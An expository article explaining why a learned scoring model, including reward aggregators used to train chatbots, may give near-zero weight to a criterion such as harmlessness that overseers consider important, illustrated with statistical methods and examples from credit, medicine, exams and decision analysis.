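# When a learned model gives almost no weight to a criterion its overseers called important

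## Learned scoring models and the people who oversee them

A learned aggregator is a model, fitted to data, that combines scores on several criteria into one overall score or prediction. A criterion is a named input that someone measures, such as age, debt-to-income ratio or harmlessness. Hospitals use such models to rank patients by risk, lenders use them to grade applicants, and AI developers use them to score the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots. The people in charge usually have views about which criteria matter, and the fitted weights sometimes conflict with those views. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained an aggregator of a kind that can guide a chatbot's training, and found that its harmlessness rating contributed almost nothing to the overall score.

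Giving harmlessness almost no weight is not necessarily a fault. Harmlessness may have made no difference to the scores the model had to reproduce. Another rating may already have carried the same information, or nearly all the answers may have been safe. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how developers build these models and who gets to say what matters at each stage.

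### Building an aggregator

Developers first choose the criteria and a way to measure each one. Some criteria, such as a patient's age, come directly from records, while others must be scored by a judge. Sprejer and colleagues wrote ten scoring guides, covering truthfulness, harmlessness, clarity, conciseness, creativity and five other qualities, and had a language model apply each guide separately, with marks from 0 to 4.

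How a criterion is measured limits how much it can influence training. One training run in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) used an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier to score harmlessness. The classifier detects toxic language but not compliance with dangerous requests. The score was already 0.999 out of 1 before training began, so it could hardly rise.

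The target is the outcome or label that developers train the model to predict. A hospital might choose death within thirty days, and a lender might choose a missed repayment. Sprejer and colleagues used simulated preferences as the target. A language model played one of 14 invented characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and scored each answer as that character would. The weights in their aggregator therefore reflect the tastes of simulated people, and real users might have produced different weights.

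A fitting procedure then picks the weights that minimize the model's error on the target, commonly measured as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. Sprejer and colleagues fitted a model on 80% of 2,000 answers and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 57.5% of the variation in the characters' scores, compared with 49.8% for a plain average of the ten marks. That gain is the usual reason for learning weights instead of averaging. However, a criterion receives weight only to the extent that using it reduces the error, regardless of why the developers included it.

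### Linear, additive and pairwise scores

The simplest aggregator is a linear score:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here y is the overall score, x₁ to xₖ are the measured criteria, and b₁ to bₖ are their weights. Most versions also add a constant. The weight b₁ is how much y changes when x₁ rises by one unit and the other criteria stay fixed. Its size depends on the unit, so the weight per year of age is a tenth of the weight per decade.

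In a linear score, a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4. An answer marked 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness scores 5.4 + 1.6 = 7, and an answer marked 5 and 10 scores 3 + 4 = 7. Weighted averages are common in chatbot training, and *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises them for treating such different answers as equal.

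Developers do not always learn the weights from labels. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems in which a rubric, a written set of criteria for judging an answer, supplies the x's, and the reward is again a weighted sum. Designers of such systems may assign the weights, learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adapt them during training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

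Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because an automated judge may separate good from bad answers by a wider margin on one criterion than on another. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion's effective coefficient is its assigned weight multiplied by that margin. For one judge they measured, the margin averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

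An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

y = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₖ(xₖ)

Each s is a smooth function fitted to the data, so a criterion's effect can be steep in one range and flat in another. Sprejer and colleagues used this form, with one curve for each of the ten marks. In such a model, a near-zero weight means a curve that is nearly flat throughout.

Neither formula lets the effect of one criterion depend on another. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, give an example from academic peer review, where a paper's contribution may count for more if the work is also sound. A formula needs an interaction term, such as the product of the two scores, to capture this.

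Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a chatbot's answer, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers with high rewards. Lambert describes the reward as a proxy for what people want and warns that developers can optimise for it too much. The standard reward model takes the whole text as input, with no separate input for harmlessness, so it has no harmlessness weight to inspect. A learned aggregator used in its place has a visible weight for each criterion, and a criterion with zero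 weight has no direct influence on the reward.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities.

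Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, combined this formula with a linear score. They had a language model rate answers on 13 qualities that they believed to underlie human choices, and put the ratings on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1. They then fitted the weights that best predicted which answer in each pair was preferred. To keep only the most important qualities, they added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pulls weak criteria further towards zero. With ratings from GPT-3.5, the three largest weights on one dataset were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality.

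One of their examples compares two answers to a question about what one can create with the programming language Java. One answer was a full sentence about applications and the other was the single word "Robots". The longer answer scored higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail and 2.26 on factuality. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives about 0.83, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 70% chance that a person prefers the longer answer, based on those three qualities alone. Factuality contributes about half of the total, even though its weight is the smallest of the three, because the two answers differ most on it.

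### Who states what matters, and when

Overseers are the people who commission, supervise or answer for the model, such as a hospital's clinical directors, a bank's risk officers and its regulator, or the safety staff of an AI company. Stakeholders are the people its decisions affect, such as patients, borrowers and users. Stakeholders may or may not have a say in oversight. One person can be both, such as a doctor who supervises a triage model and later becomes a patient it triages.

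Overseers tend to state their views early and in words. They choose the criteria and the target, and in AI companies they also write documents such as constitutions and rubrics. A constitution lists principles for a model's behaviour across all requests, while many rubrics apply to a single request. Rubrics can include numerical weights for importance. Lambert's book reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics in which essential, important and optional criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. Another rubric in the book marks each item as a hard rule or a principle.

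Stakeholders more often influence a model late, through their actions. A user clicks a thumbs-down or picks one of two answers; a borrower repays or defaults. Developers turn these actions into labels, which become the model's training target. As an exception, Lambert mentions experiments in which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, trained models on principles that outside groups had drafted. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and produced a safety policy, and they leave the design of that policy outside the scope of their work.

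Paid labellers, who compare answers, stand between the two groups. They follow the overseers' instructions and use their own judgement when the instructions don't cover a case. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some labellers ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

This division of labour can lead to conflict, because the overseers decide which criteria enter the model, while the labels determine how much weight each one gets. A safety team can insist on including a harmlessness score, but the score's weight may then be fitted to the choices of people who were thinking about something else.

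Mu and colleagues narrowed that gap by taking the labels from the written policy itself. They generated sample answers of known quality, ranked them by the policy's rules, and fitted weights for a set of safety features. They then added the weighted sum of those features to an existing helpfulness reward. The fitting procedure penalised every pair in which the better answer did not score at least one point higher. Under that design, a near-zero weight means that the model can reproduce the overseers' own ranking almost without that feature. In Go and colleagues' model, the same weight would reflect human choices.

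### Possible explanations of a near-zero weight

A criterion that overseers called important can get a weight close to zero for six broad reasons, and several can apply at once.

The criterion may be irrelevant in the strict sense that, in the population where the model is used, it adds no information about the right target once the other criteria are known. A used-car buyer may care a great deal about colour, but colour is unlikely to improve a forecast of next year's repair bills once the make, age and mileage are known. If so, the overseers can drop the criterion without making the predictions worse.

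An informative criterion can also get no weight because it is redundant, meaning that other criteria already provide its information. Houses with more rooms sell for more, but a model that includes floor area may have little use for the number of rooms. The room count would regain its weight if the model were refitted without floor area.

Sometimes an effect exists but does not show up in the data. If every flat in a building has a smoke alarm, the building's fire records cannot show what smoke alarms do, and a model fitted to those records will give alarms no weight. Comparisons between answers have the same weakness. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between two answers, so a dataset made up of pairs of equally harmless answers contains no information about the weight of harmlessness.

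The model may have been trained to predict the wrong thing. A model that predicts diners' star ratings will probably give little weight to kitchen hygiene, since diners seldom see the kitchen. A health inspector who called hygiene important had food poisoning in mind, and training the model on more star ratings would not fix it.

A model may also give an important criterion almost no weight because the model has the wrong form. Suppose a cook serves the same soup with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 grams of salt, and guests rate the five versions 2, 6, 8, 6 and 2. Salt matters, but the best straight line through those ratings is flat, so a linear score would give salt a weight of zero. An additive model would capture this rise and fall. Researchers often skip the check that would reveal the problem. Kitch and Shah cite a survey of 83 papers that assumed a linear model and needed to test that assumption,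 of which only 15 did so directly.

A model is mis-specified when its target, data, measurement or functional form does not represent what the overseers wanted it to capture. Hidden effects, wrong targets and wrong functional forms are all kinds of mis-specification, and each needs a different repair, such as new data, a new target or a new formula.

The remaining possibility is that the overseers meant to set a rule, not to claim that the criterion predicts people's choices. An analyst who predicts football league results from match statistics might find that handballs have no weight, and the referee would still be right to disallow a goal scored by hand. An overseer who calls harmlessness important may likewise mean that a harmful answer should fail however helpful it is. A weight fitted to people's past choices does not show whether that rule is good.

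## What a near-zero weight does and does not show

A near-zero weight is weak evidence that a criterion is irrelevant, because weight, importance and relevance are different properties, and any one of them can be high while another is low. A fitted weight describes how one formula uses a criterion. Importance is how much of the model's accuracy, or of the variation in its scores, depends on the criterion across a given set of cases. A criterion is relevant if it carries information about the target, whether or not a particular formula uses it.

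### A large weight with little importance

Suppose a company scores its customer-service replies and deducts 5 points from any reply that discloses another customer's data. These disclosures occur in 1 reply in 1,000, independently of the replies' other qualities. Those other qualities make the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

A yes-or-no criterion that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The violation therefore adds 5² × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.025 to the variance of the scores, while the other qualities add 2² = 4. The violation accounts for 0.025 / 4.025, or about 0.6%, of the total variance.

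The weight is still large. One violation lowers a reply's score by 5 points, or two and a half standard deviations of all the other qualities combined, which is enough to push an average reply below more than 99% of the clean ones. The criterion's importance is low only because violations are rare. If they occurred in 1 reply in 10, the same penalty would explain 36% of the variance. Anyone who ranks criteria by importance will see this one near the bottom and may wrongly conclude that the model barely penalizes leaks.

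### A zero weight on an informative criterion

The opposite case needs two criteria that overlap. Suppose a school forecasts final exam marks from a mock exam and from homework. An analyst first standardises all three sets of marks, which means rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two criteria correlate ρ with each other, and r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, the weights that minimise the squared error are

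b₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

b₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Let the mock exam correlate 0.60 with the final mark, homework 0.48, and the two criteria 0.8 with each other. Then homework gets

b₂ = (0.48 − 0.8 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.64) = 0

and the mock exam gets a weight of 0.60. Homework on its own would get a weight of 0.48 and explain 0.48², or 23%, of the variance in final marks. The mock exam alone explains 36%, and the two together also explain 36%. Homework adds nothing because its correlation with the final mark is exactly what its overlap with the mock exam would produce.

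Homework marks get almost no weight because they are redundant with the mock exam. A teacher who says that homework matters is right that pupils with good homework marks do better, but the school can forecast exam results equally well without those marks. A criterion with no connection to the exam, such as the pupil's shoe size, would also get a near-zero weight. Refitting the model without the mock exam distinguishes the two cases, because homework's weight rises to 0.48 while shoe size stays at zero.

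### Six ways to measure a criterion's contribution

The raw coefficient is the weight in the criterion's own units. The standardised coefficient is the raw one multiplied by the criterion's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's. Standardising makes the weights on age and income comparable, but it also shrinks the weight of anything rare, so the 5-point penalty for a data leak becomes a standardised weight of −0.08. An overseer who sees "almost no weight" in a table should check which coefficient the table contains. Go and colleagues put their chatbot ratings on a common scale before fitting, so their weights are standardised.

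Permutation importance measures how far a finished model depends on a criterion. An analyst shuffles the criterion's values among the cases, leaves the model unchanged and records how much its error grows. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio that they call model reliance:

model reliance = error with the criterion scrambled / original error

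A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the criterion, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling the criterion doubles the error. For the mock exam, the mean squared error rises from 0.64 to 1.36, a ratio of about 2.1. For homework, the ratio is 1. Shuffling works less well when criteria are correlated, because it creates cases that never occur, such as a toddler who weighs 90 kilograms. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures how much the model relies on only the information that the other criteria cannot supply.

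A developer deciding whether to stop collecting a criterion needs a different test, which is to refit the model without it and compare the accuracy. Dropping homework doesn't reduce the explained variance. Dropping the mock exam lowers it by 13 percentage points, from 36% to 23%. That loss is smaller than shuffling suggested because homework carries some of the same information, which the refitted model can use. The method can mislead when two criteria are near-duplicates, because dropping either one barely changes the accuracy, though dropping both would make the forecast much worse.

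Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit. The analyst adds the criteria one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes when it enters. With two criteria there are two orders. Homework contributes 23 points of explained variance if it enters first and none if it enters second, so it gets 11.5. The mock exam contributes 36 if it enters first and 13 if it enters second, so it gets 24.5. Homework therefore gets about a third of the 36 points despite its zero weight. SHAP, a popular software method, applies the same averaging to the predictions of a single fitted model. In its usual form for linear models, it gives a zero-weight criterion no credit, so two analysts who both report "Shapley values" can disagree about homework.

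The p-value is the probability of getting a fitted weight at least this far from zero if the true weight were zero. It depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect, so it does not measure effect size alone. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (Lyu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compared false alarm rates among intensive-care patients who had and had not received fluids or a diuretic. The rates were 53.3% and 51.2%, with a p-value of 0.008. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even though it is only 2.1 percentage points.

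Large p-values can also mislead. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports on 27 people who recorded how often they made love and how often they argued with their partners. Neither rate was a statistically significant predictor of how happy they said they were, but the difference between the two rates was, with a correlation of 0.40.

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value here because it shows which weights are compatible with the data. With 200 pupils, the 95% interval for a fitted homework weight of zero would run from about −0.18 to 0.18. If the two criteria were uncorrelated and the unexplained variance were the same, it would run from −0.11 to 0.11.

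| Measure | What it captures | Data leak | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | Change in score per unit of the criterion | −5 points | 0 |
| Standardised coefficient | The same change, in standard deviations | −0.08 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Extra squared error when the values are shuffled | 0.05, against a total variance of about 4 | None |
| Drop and refit | Explained variance lost without the criterion | 0.6 percentage points | None |
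| Shapley value | Average gain in explained variance over all orders of entry | 0.6 percentage points | 11.5 percentage points |
| p-value | Evidence against a true weight of zero | Depends on the number of replies | Above 0.05 in 95% of samples |

### How the lasso chooses among correlated criteria

The homework weight was exactly zero because the correlations were chosen to make it zero. In practice, exact zeros usually come from the lasso, a fitting method that penalizes the total size of the weights and so removes weak criteria.

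When criteria are correlated, which of them gets the weight can be close to arbitrary. Suppose two standardised criteria correlate 0.95 with each other and, in one sample, 0.50 and 0.47 with the outcome. A lasso that minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights gives them weights of 0.40 and 0. In another sample, chance might reverse the two correlations with the outcome, and the weights would swap. If the criteria are exact duplicates, every way of splitting the weight between them fits equally well at the same penalty, so the result depends on the software.

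The lasso can split the weight between two positively correlated criteria. If both criteria in the example correlated 0.50 with the outcome, it would give each a weight of about 0.21. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) treats the lasso as the extreme case, in which one criterion takes all the weight at any positive correlation, but that is too strong as a general rule.

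Their main theorem, which covers other models too, is that no ranking of strongly overlapping criteria can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. When two criteria are interchangeable in the data, some well-fitting models rely more on one and some on the other. Because of this, a complete ranking that is faithful to each model must change from model to model. They propose averaging the Shapley values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the criteria are interchangeable.

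Caraker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation is typically 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. If the model were retrained 20 times with only the random seed changed, income could rank first in about half the runs and the ratio in the other half. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, so the reason in the letter could depend on the seed. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

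Instability varies across criteria, however. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined models of credit-card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest criteria kept fairly stable ranks, while those in the middle moved around. The study used one dataset and one type of model. If the pattern is general, a criterion that ranks last in one training run will probably rank last in the next, so the random seed is a poor explanation for its position, though redundancy could still explain it.

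### Near-equivalent models

Breiman (2001) named the wider problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident. With 30 candidate variables there are about 140,000 five-variable equations, and many of them can have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could also produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and 100 training runs of a small neural network produced 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

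Models that fit almost equally well can give the same criterion weights of opposite sign. In the exam example, weights of 0.47 for the mock exam and 0.17 for homework explain 35% of the variance, one percentage point below the maximum, and so do weights of 0.73 and −0.17. With three or more criteria, the weights can vary even more. *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk* states that once an analyst accepts a small drop in explained variance, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well, and many of them look little like the optimal set. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that an analyst who hopes to learn how the world works from a fitted formula cannot determine which of the equally good models generated the data.

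Fisher and colleagues therefore replace the single importance figure with a range, which they call model class reliance. They collect all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance on the criterion among them. If the range runs from 1 (no reliance) to well above 1, a model could have relied on the criterion and still performed about as well. If the whole range is close to 1, no good model of that type makes much use of the criterion, which is far stronger evidence than a near-zero weight in one model. They used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, without access to the model. They found that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

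Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, take a similar approach to models of a decision-maker's judgements, searching for every set of criteria that can reproduce the judgements without an unnecessary member. A criterion that appears in all of these sets is core, and one that appears in none is dispensable. For the other criteria, the number of sets that include a criterion indicates how likely the decision-maker is to have used it.

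Even a range of importance values depends on which criteria the dataset includes. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) studied 10,459 people in a credit dataset from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. The share of a borrower's accounts that carried a balance looked important when it was the only variable. When the analysis included other variables, the interval for its importance included zero. A risk score bought from outside agencies stayed important in every near-optimal model, but the dataset lacked likely predictors such as income. Donnelly and colleagues calculated how much an unmeasured variable would have to contribute for a good model to do without the purchased score. It would be enough if models reached 68% accuracy with that variable held fixed, compared with 71% for the best existing model.

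Some models make the same predictions but rely on different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a comparison of two credit-scoring models whose predictions were identical for every person in the data. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An organisation can exploit this by publishing whichever model has the more presentable explanation, without losing accuracy. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability" and proposes a way to measure it in software that fits many models automatically.

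In other cases the models' predictions conflict, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Mitigating the Multiplicity Burden* (Cavus, 2026) measured it on nine public credit-risk datasets with between 1,000 and 251,503 records. Software trained 20 models for each dataset, and Cavus kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Among people with the rarer outcome, usually default, an average of about 14% of the retained models disagreed with the best model about a given person. Near the cut-off between acceptance and rejection, disagreement reached 50–80% in some datasets.

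The 5% margin is generous, since it would accept a model with an AUC of 0.76 alongside one with 0.80, and a stricter margin might reduce the conflict. Calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, reduced the conflict from 14% to below 10%. It makes decisions more consistent but doesn't determine which criteria deserve the weight.

### Two models of kidney injury

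In a medical comparison that includes doctors' opinions, Lyu and colleagues trained two kinds of model to warn of acute kidney injury, using data from 52,356 admissions to intensive care in Switzerland. One kind used boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in time order. Both used the same list of 28 variables.

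The best tree model and the LSTM performed similarly. The tree model scored 65.7% and the LSTM 62.6% on a summary measure of how well alarms match real injuries, where 100% is perfect. When the researchers set each model to catch 80% of injuries, about 49% of its alarms were correct.

They then shuffled one variable at a time. The trees depended most on the time since admission, followed by tube feeding and body weight. The LSTM depended most on dialysis, and tube feeding, urine output and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) were also important. A hospital that trained only one of these models would get a different account of what predicts kidney injury depending on which one it trained.

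Two intensive-care physicians rated how relevant each variable was, and Lyu and colleagues averaged the ratings of each model's top variables. The LSTM's choices were closer to the physicians' opinions when the lists were short, but the trees' choices were closer at 15 variables. Because there were only two raters and the result changed with the length of the list, agreement with experts gave no clear reason to prefer either model. The more accurate model ranked time since admission first, and the researchers could not explain why that variable was useful.

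### Why many weightings predict almost equally well

Decades earlier, psychologists had found that a model's weights can change a lot without making its predictions worse. Dawes tried to predict how highly faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, though only 23 students had comparable committee ratings. Predictions from fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings when tested on students outside the fitting sample, and predictions from equal weights on the three standardised criteria correlated 0.48.

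Equal weights can predict better than fitted weights because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per criterion to predict new cases better than equal weights. *Psychological AI* later described a test on 20 forecasting tasks in which weights rounded to +1 or −1 predicted better, on average, than precise regression weights. But according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, equal weighting can do worse than the best single criterion when that criterion is strong and the others are weak and strongly correlated.

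A zero weight may therefore be an accident of fitting, especially in a small sample. A small sample is less likely to explain the harmlessness result of Sprejer and colleagues, who fitted ten criteria to 1,600 answers, or 160 answers per criterion. However, their model fitted a flexible curve for each criterion, which needs more data than a single weight.

The looseness also means that overseers can often restore a criterion with little loss of fit. If the school insists on a homework weight of 0.2 and refits the mock exam's weight around it, the model explains 34.6% of the variance instead of 36%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how developers can look for such alternatives systematically. Because listing every near-equivalent model is usually impractical, the methods search for one with a desired property, such as less discrimination.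 A small loss of fit does not by itself make the restored weight right, but it does mean that "the data require a zero" is often a poor argument against the overseers.

### When redundancy stops being harmless

A redundant criterion is safe to leave out only while the other criteria still carry its information. Suppose again that two criteria correlate 0.95, and that only the second affects the outcome, with a correlation of 0.50. The first predicts the outcome only through its correlation with the second, so its own correlation with the outcome is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A lasso that happened to keep the first and drop the second would explain 23% of the variance instead of 25%, and few developers would notice the difference.

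If the model is then applied to a population where the two criteria correlate only 0.3, the first criterion's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.15, and the model explains about 2% of the variance. A model built on the second criterion would still explain 25%. Accuracy measured on the original population would not reveal this difference. Explanations can also fail when the cases change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that for any single simplified explanation of a complex model, one can construct a set of cases on which it fails.

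People can also break the correlation on purpose. A lender's model might give no weight to the amount a borrower owes on credit cards because the percentage of the card limit in use carries nearly the same information. Applicants who learn this can ask for a higher limit, which lowers the percentage without reducing their debt.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a chatbot's reward gives no weight to harmlessness because polite answers in the training data were nearly always harmless. Training then makes the answers more polite, but nothing in the reward keeps them harmless.

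## What people mean when they say a criterion matters

A near-zero weight contradicts an overseer only if the overseer's claim was about what the weight measures. People who agree that a criterion matters often mean different things by it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Most thought time on the waiting list was important. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some counted the years a patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in order.

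### Five claims

Suppose a hospital fits a model to predict how long patients will live after a transplant, and the model gives waiting time a weight close to zero. A member of the transplant committee objects that waiting time matters. She could be making any of five claims.

She may mean that waiting time predicts survival. The near-zero weight is evidence against this only if she means that waiting time improves a forecast that already uses the other criteria. Waiting time could still predict survival well on its own, as homework did in the exam forecast.

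Someone who says waiting time matters may mean that a longer wait for a kidney causes earlier death. Years on dialysis can damage the heart, and a damaged heart shortens life. If the model includes a measure of heart function, it can forecast survival without data on how long the damage took to build up. Waiting time may then get no weight even though shorter waits would save lives. A near-zero weight refutes a causal claim only if we also assume that no other criterion in the model lies on the path from the cause to the effect, and that nothing outside the model offsets the effect.

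She may hold that a fair queue is part of what makes an allocation good, whether or not anyone lives longer because of it. Survival data have no bearing on that view, because the target does not include fairness. If the hospital had fitted the model to the committee's past choices instead, a near-zero weight would suggest that members had not acted on the principle in those cases, though they might still be right to hold it.

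Waiting time could also enter as a veto. The committee might want a minimum wait, so that nobody who joined the list last month receives a kidney, however well they score otherwise. A near-zero weight does not rule out such a veto, because waiting time can get a weight of exactly zero even when every decision in the data respects the minimum.

Finally, law or fairness may require the hospital to consider waiting time. US credit law similarly requires lenders to count alimony as income if the applicant relies on it and the payments are likely to continue. A lender whose model gives alimony no weight may be breaking the law, even if the model learned to do so.

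The word "irrelevant" is just as ambiguous. Almost everyone Keswani and colleagues interviewed said, without prompting, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant to kidney allocation. They gave equity as their reason, so they meant that these features must not count. Whether any of these features predicts survival is a separate question, as is who has the authority to settle a claim about values.

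### Stated and inferred weights

Overseers also make claims about themselves, such as "I always look at the applicant's savings". Psychologists have tested such claims against people's actual judgements, often using Egon Brunswik's model of judgement, the lens model.

Imagine a fruit buyer who has to guess how sweet a melon is without cutting it open, and who relies on its colour, its weight and the sound it makes when tapped. One set of weights describes how those three criteria relate to the melon's actual sweetness. Another describes how they relate to the buyer's guesses. Later researchers turned this picture into an equation. If whatever the linear formula misses about sweetness is unrelated to whatever it misses about the guesses, then

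accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy is the correlation between the guesses and the actual sweetness. Rₑ is the correlation between sweetness and the best linear forecast of it, and Rₛ is the correlation between the guesses and the best linear forecast of those guesses. G is the correlation between the two forecasts. If Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.9 and G is 0.6, the accuracy is 0.38. An equally consistent buyer who used the right relative weights would have a G of 1 and an accuracy of 0.63.

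Colour could get zero weight in either formula. In a model of sweetness, that would mean colour does not improve the forecast. In a model of the buyer's guesses, it would mean the buyer does not use colour, at least not in a way that a linear formula can detect. The kidney-injury models of Lyu and colleagues modelled an outcome, whereas the aggregator of Sprejer and colleagues modelled simulated judgements.

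Researchers use policy capturing to find the weights behind a person's judgements. They show the person many cases described by the same criteria, record a rating for each case and fit a model to the ratings. They then ask the person how much weight each criterion got, for example by asking for 100 points to be divided among the criteria, and compare the answers with the fitted weights.

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in Standard & Poor's reports. Slovic used analysis of variance to separate the effects of single factors from the effects of combinations, and found that combinations substantially affected both brokers' ratings. A linear model without interaction terms would miss these effects.

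Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed research on how judges weigh criteria. Three criteria usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variation in a judge's ratings. When judges described their own weighting, they tended to overstate how much they relied on minor criteria and understate how much they relied on the few major ones.

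Experience did not seem to help. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman had 13 stockbrokers and five students rate stocks based on eight factors, and the brokers with longer careers tended to describe their own weighting less accurately. The sample was very small, and the researchers presented the experiment as an illustration of a method, not a finished investigation.

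Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They held that people who give reasons are often offering a plausible theory of why anyone would have judged that way. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of these shoppers, 40% chose the rightmost pair and 12% the leftmost. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

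Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that some of these tests were unfair, because an effect like that of position appears only when a researcher compares many people, so no single shopper could have observed it. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later gave students an easier task, which was to find their own fitted weights among those of several people. The students succeeded far more often than they would have by guessing. People may therefore know more about their own priorities than they can express in numbers.

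If a bank's loan officers insist that savings matter but a model of the bank's past decisions gives savings almost no weight, the officers may well be overstating a minor criterion. But they may use savings only in combination with other facts, or only in a few cases. They may also be thinking of a much wider range of savings than the bank's applicants have.

### Why an importance rating needs a range

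Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, put little trust in importance ratings that do not state the range over which each criterion varies. A tenant may say that rent is more important than the commute, but if the available flats differ by £10 a month in rent and by an hour in travel time, the tenant will probably choose by the commute.

Suppose the tenant would pay £5 more a month for each minute off the commute. The flats on offer cost between £900 and £1,300 a month and are between 20 and 60 minutes from work. The full range of rent is worth £400 to the tenant, and the full range of commutes is worth 40 × £5 = £200. If both criteria run from 0 for the worst flat to 1 for the best, rent has a weight of 400/600 = 0.67 and the commute has 0.33. Now suppose that only flats costing between £1,000 and £1,100 remain, with the same range of commutes.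 The range of rent is now worth £100 and the range of commutes is still worth £200, so rent has a weight of 0.33 and the commute has 0.67, even though the tenant would still pay £5 a month for each minute saved.

Overseers who rate harmlessness as a chatbot's most important quality are probably comparing a safe answer with instructions for building a weapon. If the answers in the training data range only from harmless to slightly rude, a small standardised weight on harmlessness may be right for those answers without contradicting the overseers.

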